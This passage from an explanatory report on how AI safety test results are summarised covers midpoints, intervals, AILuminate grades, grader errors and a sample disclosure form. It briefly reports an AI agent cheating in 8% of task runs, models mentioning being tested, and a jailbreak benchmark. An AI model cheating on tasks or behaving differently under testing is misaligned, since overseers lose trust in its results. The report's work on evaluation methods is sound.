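| Self-harm | 1–3% | 3–5% |
| Average of midpoints | 3.3% | 4% |

The bands don't settle which model has the lower average, because Aster's true average could be anything from 1% to 5.7% and Birch's anything from 3% to 5%. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer down to a set of values and any more exact answer depends on an assumption. Aster's model seems safer here on the assumption that the true rates lie, on average, halfway up their bands.

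Statisticians who work with binned data, such as incomes reported in brackets, make the same kind of assumption. Midpoints work well when values are spread evenly within each bin. Failure rates probably aren't spread evenly, since most models fail rarely and a few fail often. If failure rates across many models followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 2%, the models in a 0–10% band would average 1.9%, well below the 5% midpoint.

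If the ranges in the table are confidence intervals, the averages have narrower ranges than adding up the endpoints would give, because the errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction. Assuming independent and symmetric errors, the averages are 3.3 ± 1.7 for Aster and 4 ± 0.6 for Birch. Birch's average is higher by 0.7 ± 1.8 points, a range that includes zero, so the results still don't show which model is better.

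### When a midpoint is harmless

If a developer calculates an interval as a score plus or minus a margin, the midpoint is the score. With two runs, the midpoint of the two scores is their mean. The midpoint can also be close to the score when the interval is asymmetric. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The midpoint is 81.5%, which is 1.5 points below the score, a small difference in an interval 15 points wide.

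A reader who has only ranges can use midpoints as a rough guide if the ranges are of the same kind, narrow and far apart. For example, the midpoints of 20–22% and 40–43% wouldn't mislead anyone about which result is higher. A developer doesn't need to use midpoints, because it has the underlying results.

### How AILuminate sets its grades

AILuminate is MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, the official test consists of 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, privacy and unqualified medical or financial advice. Several AI graders jointly decide whether each answer violates a common standard. The grade depends mainly on a ratio:

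ratio = share of the system's answers that violate the standard / the same share for a reference system.

The table shows the rules, and what they would mean if the reference system's rate were 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the standard | 0–12 |
| Very Good | Ratio of at most 0.5 | 13–120 |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121–359 |
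| Fair | Ratio of at least 1.5 but below 3 | 360–719 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 720 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning relatively open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the higher of their two violation rates. This guarantees that at least two such systems earn a Good or better, and it makes every grade except Excellent relative. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cautions that a good grade indicates that a system's risk is no higher than the reference system's, not that the system is free of risk.

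The standard rises as small open models improve. If the reference rate fell from 2% to 1%, a model with a rate of 2.5% would drop from Good to Fair without having changed. MLCommons intends the standard to rise, but readers can't compare grades from different years unless they know each year's reference rate.

*AILuminate* acknowledges that the uncertainty of a result can span several grades, mostly because the automatic graders make errors. MLCommons designed the graders to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. The paper argues that these false flags affect the grades much less than the rates themselves, because the reference system's rate has the same bias.

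That is only partly right, as the formula for grader error in an earlier section shows. Suppose, using invented rates, that the graders catch 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones. A reference system with a true rate of 2% would then measure 4.8%, and a model with a true rate of 1% would measure 3.9%. The model's ratio to the reference would be 0.81 instead of 0.5, so it would get a Good instead of a Very Good. A model with a true rate of 6% would have a ratio of 1.8 instead of 3, and get a Fair instead of a Poor. False alarms add almost the same amount to every rate, which pulls the ratios towards 1 and the grades towards Good.

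False alarms also affect the top grade, which has an absolute threshold. With these graders, even a perfectly safe model would have a measured rate of 3% and could not reach Excellent. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which reports a related test of attempts to get around safeguards, notes that no system earned an Excellent on that test or on version 1.0. The models may not have been safe enough, but false alarms could be part of the reason.

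### What happens at a boundary

In the table, models with 121 and 359 violations both get a Good, although the second gave almost three times as many unsafe answers. A model with 360 violations gets a Fair, although nobody could tell it apart in use from the one with 359. Chance matters most near a boundary. If the reference rate stays at 2%, a model with a true rate of 2.9% should get a Good, but would get a Fair about a quarter of the time because of the particular prompts in the test.

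Boundaries also change what a developer gains from making its model safer. A developer whose model has 370 violations can earn a better grade by removing 11, but one whose model has 350 would have to remove 230 to reach the next grade, so it has little reason to remove any. MLCommons provides a practice set of 12,000 prompts from the same pool, which lets developers estimate which side of a boundary their models are on. If they stopped just inside a grade, customers could not tell from the grades alone. Publishing the violation rate with the grade would restore much of the incentive, because customers could see the difference between 350 violations and 130.

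A buyer who looks only at the overall grade can also miss one very weak area. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 12% of the weapons prompts and 1.5% of the prompts for each of the other 11 hazards. That is 285 violations in total, which earns an overall grade of Good. MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard, and the model's grade for weapons would be Poor if the reference rate for that hazard were also 2%.

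Each hazard grade rests on only 1,000 prompts, so it is less certain. If a model has 15 violations and the reference system has 10, the ratio is 1.5 and the grade is Fair. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.3, which covers Good, Fair and Poor.

Converting letter grades into numbers and averaging them adds another assumption, that the step from D to C is equal to the step from B to A. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, and the final grades are averages of their assessments. The experts may not have seen the steps between grades as equal. The grades also describe how a company manages risk, so a C+ in this index and a Good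 from AILuminate measure different things.

### The case for grades

Most people who decide whether to use a model are not statisticians. A school administrator who reads that 2% of a chatbot's answers violated a safety standard cannot tell whether that is good, but she can if the chatbot is graded relative to other systems. *AILuminate* says the single overall grade is for yes-or-no decisions by non-technical users, such as whether to buy a system or permit its use.

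In IEEE Spectrum in April 2024, members of MLCommons proposed a "pyramid" of information with a single grade at the top, like a film rating or a car safety score. Below it would be a grade for each type of hazard, and at the bottom would be details of the tests, with sample prompts and answers. Readers could stop at the level of detail they needed. The record of Euro NCAP's crash ratings suggests that a simple rating can be useful when the testing behind it is sound.

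A coarse grade can be less misleading than a precise number. If two models score 2.0% and 2.1%, a league table ranks one above the other for no good reason, while AILuminate grades both as Good.

Grade labels can still mislead. *AILuminate* defines Very Good as "substantially fewer" violations than the reference system, while the page for the jailbreak benchmark explains the same grade as "somewhat better". Plain numbers can also be clear to lay readers if they come with a description of what they count. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a cheating rate of 8.0% on ordinary tasks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and describes the figure as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

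On balance, grades are useful at the top of a disclosure but should never replace the rate and its interval. The disclosure should show when a grade is near a boundary, for instance as "Good, close to Fair". A legal limit should apply to the rate itself.

### An estimate with the right interval

NIST's draft guidance on automated tests, AI 800-2, is voluntary. It recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with scores, and avoiding claims that go beyond what a test covers (reported in Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*). The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which builds on this draft, adds that the summary figure should suit the purpose, such as a worst-case figure for assessing risk.

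A developer should choose that figure before it sees any results. The International Network considers it best practice for testers to write, review and approve both the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. A disclosure form suits this well, since a developer can complete almost all of it in advance and leave the results blank.

The interval has to match the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. The formula in the previous section, (D + A/K) / n, gives the variance of generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, D (the variance between items) drops out, leaving A / (nK). With 200 items, five answers to each, and the earlier values of 1/6 for A and 1/12 for D, the margin of error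 is ±2.5 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.7 for generalised accuracy. If two models with these margins were 5 points apart and their errors were independent, the gap would be statistically significant for these 200 questions but not for all similar questions. A safety disclosure should normally give the wider interval.

AI 800-3 also describes a method that can narrow the interval, the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

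log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

NIST fitted such statistical models to results from 22 language models on three tests. The estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The method requires more assumptions, some of which testers can check against the data. A regulator with item-level results from every developer could fit one statistical model to all the results, which would also help it find faulty questions.

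### Results for each item

The same average can describe very different behaviour. NIST found that the tested models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of tasks about tables of data and a set about logical fallacies. On the tables, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the fallacies, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

This difference can matter a great deal in a safety test. Suppose Aster's and Birch's models both stay safe in 83% of answers, but Aster's always fails on the same 17% of requests, while Birch's fails 17% of the time on every request. An attacker who can try each request five times succeeds on 17% of them with Aster's model, but on 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%, with Birch's. Readers need the results of each attempt at each request to see this difference.

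Developers can usually publish those results without the requests themselves. If even a list of passes and failures would help an attacker, for example because the items are labelled by type of attack, developers should give it only to a trusted body such as a government institute. ISED thinks testers have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use published items to generate similar training data.

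A disclosure should also report how well the automatic grader agrees with people, and in which direction it errs. Across four tests of models that use software tools, Vaghasiya and colleagues found that experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%). On a test the researchers built, the grader disagreed with experts in 19 of 420 cases, and each time it had failed a model that the experts would have passed. Such errors make the score slightly too low, which is safe on a test of harmlessness but understates what the model can do on a test of dangerous capability.

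### The chance of exceeding a limit

If a rule sets a limit, the most useful extra figure is the chance that the true rate exceeds it. Suppose a model fails on *x* of *n* independent items and the limit is L. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test, the chance is

P(rate > L) = Σ C(n + 1, j) Lʲ (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to x.

Here C(n + 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n + 1. With 9 failures on 150 items, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds 8% is about 22%. With 36 failures on 600 items, it is about 4%. The observed rate is 6% in both cases, but the larger test gives much better evidence that the model is within the 8% limit.

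A rule could therefore require the chance to be below, say, 5%. This would give a developer with a safe model a reason to run a large test, which a rule based on midpoints or observed rates would not. The rule should also prescribe the assumption about what was likely before the test, because that assumption can matter with 20 items, though it matters little with 600.

### A model disclosure

ISED notes that some standardisation makes results easier to compare, but that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation. It expects testers to use report templates more often and wants the templates to stay flexible. One compromise is to fix a short list of fields and let developers add whatever else they consider relevant. Many of the fields below also appear in STREAM. The developer, model and results below are invented.

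| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Common refusal test, version 2.1, with 600 harmful requests |
| Model | Aster 4, final checkpoint, same as the released version |
| Conditions | Common harness; product safeguards on; five attempts per request |
| Tester | Outside institute, assigned by the regulator |
| Measure chosen in advance | Share of requests with at least one unsafe answer in five attempts |
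| Official tests of this model | One |
| Result | 36 of 600 requests (6.0%) |
| 95% interval | 4.4% to 8.2%, for new requests of the same kind |
| Chance of exceeding the 8% limit | About 4%, if the grader made no mistakes |
| Average over all attempts | 64 of 3,000 answers unsafe (2.1%) |
| Same test without safeguards | 171 of 600 requests (28.5%; interval 25.0% to 32.2%) |
| Check of the grader | People agreed with all 64 answers marked unsafe, and found 1 unsafe answer among 400 marked safe |
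| Mentions of being tested | 90 of 3,000 answers (3%) |
| Item-level results | Passes and failures public; requests and transcripts held by the regulator |
| Not covered | Long conversations, use of tools, languages other than English |

For lay readers, the developer could put a sentence above the table that is almost as short as a grade but much more informative: "In this test, Aster 4 gave at least one unsafe answer to 6 in every 100 harmful requests when the user could try five times."

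An expert would probably look next at how the grader was checked. People reread only 400 of the 2,936 answers it had marked as safe, and found one that was unsafe. That result is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.4%, or about 41 unsafe answers that the grader missed. If each of those came from a different request that the model had seemed to pass, the model would have failed on 77 requests, or 12.8%, well above the limit. The 4% chance in the table is therefore too optimistic, and the regulator should ask for a larger check before relying on it. Members of MLCommons write in IEEE Spectrum that good human ratings often cost tens of dollars per answer. At $20 each, reading the other 2,536 answers would cost about $51,000, which a large developer could easily afford.
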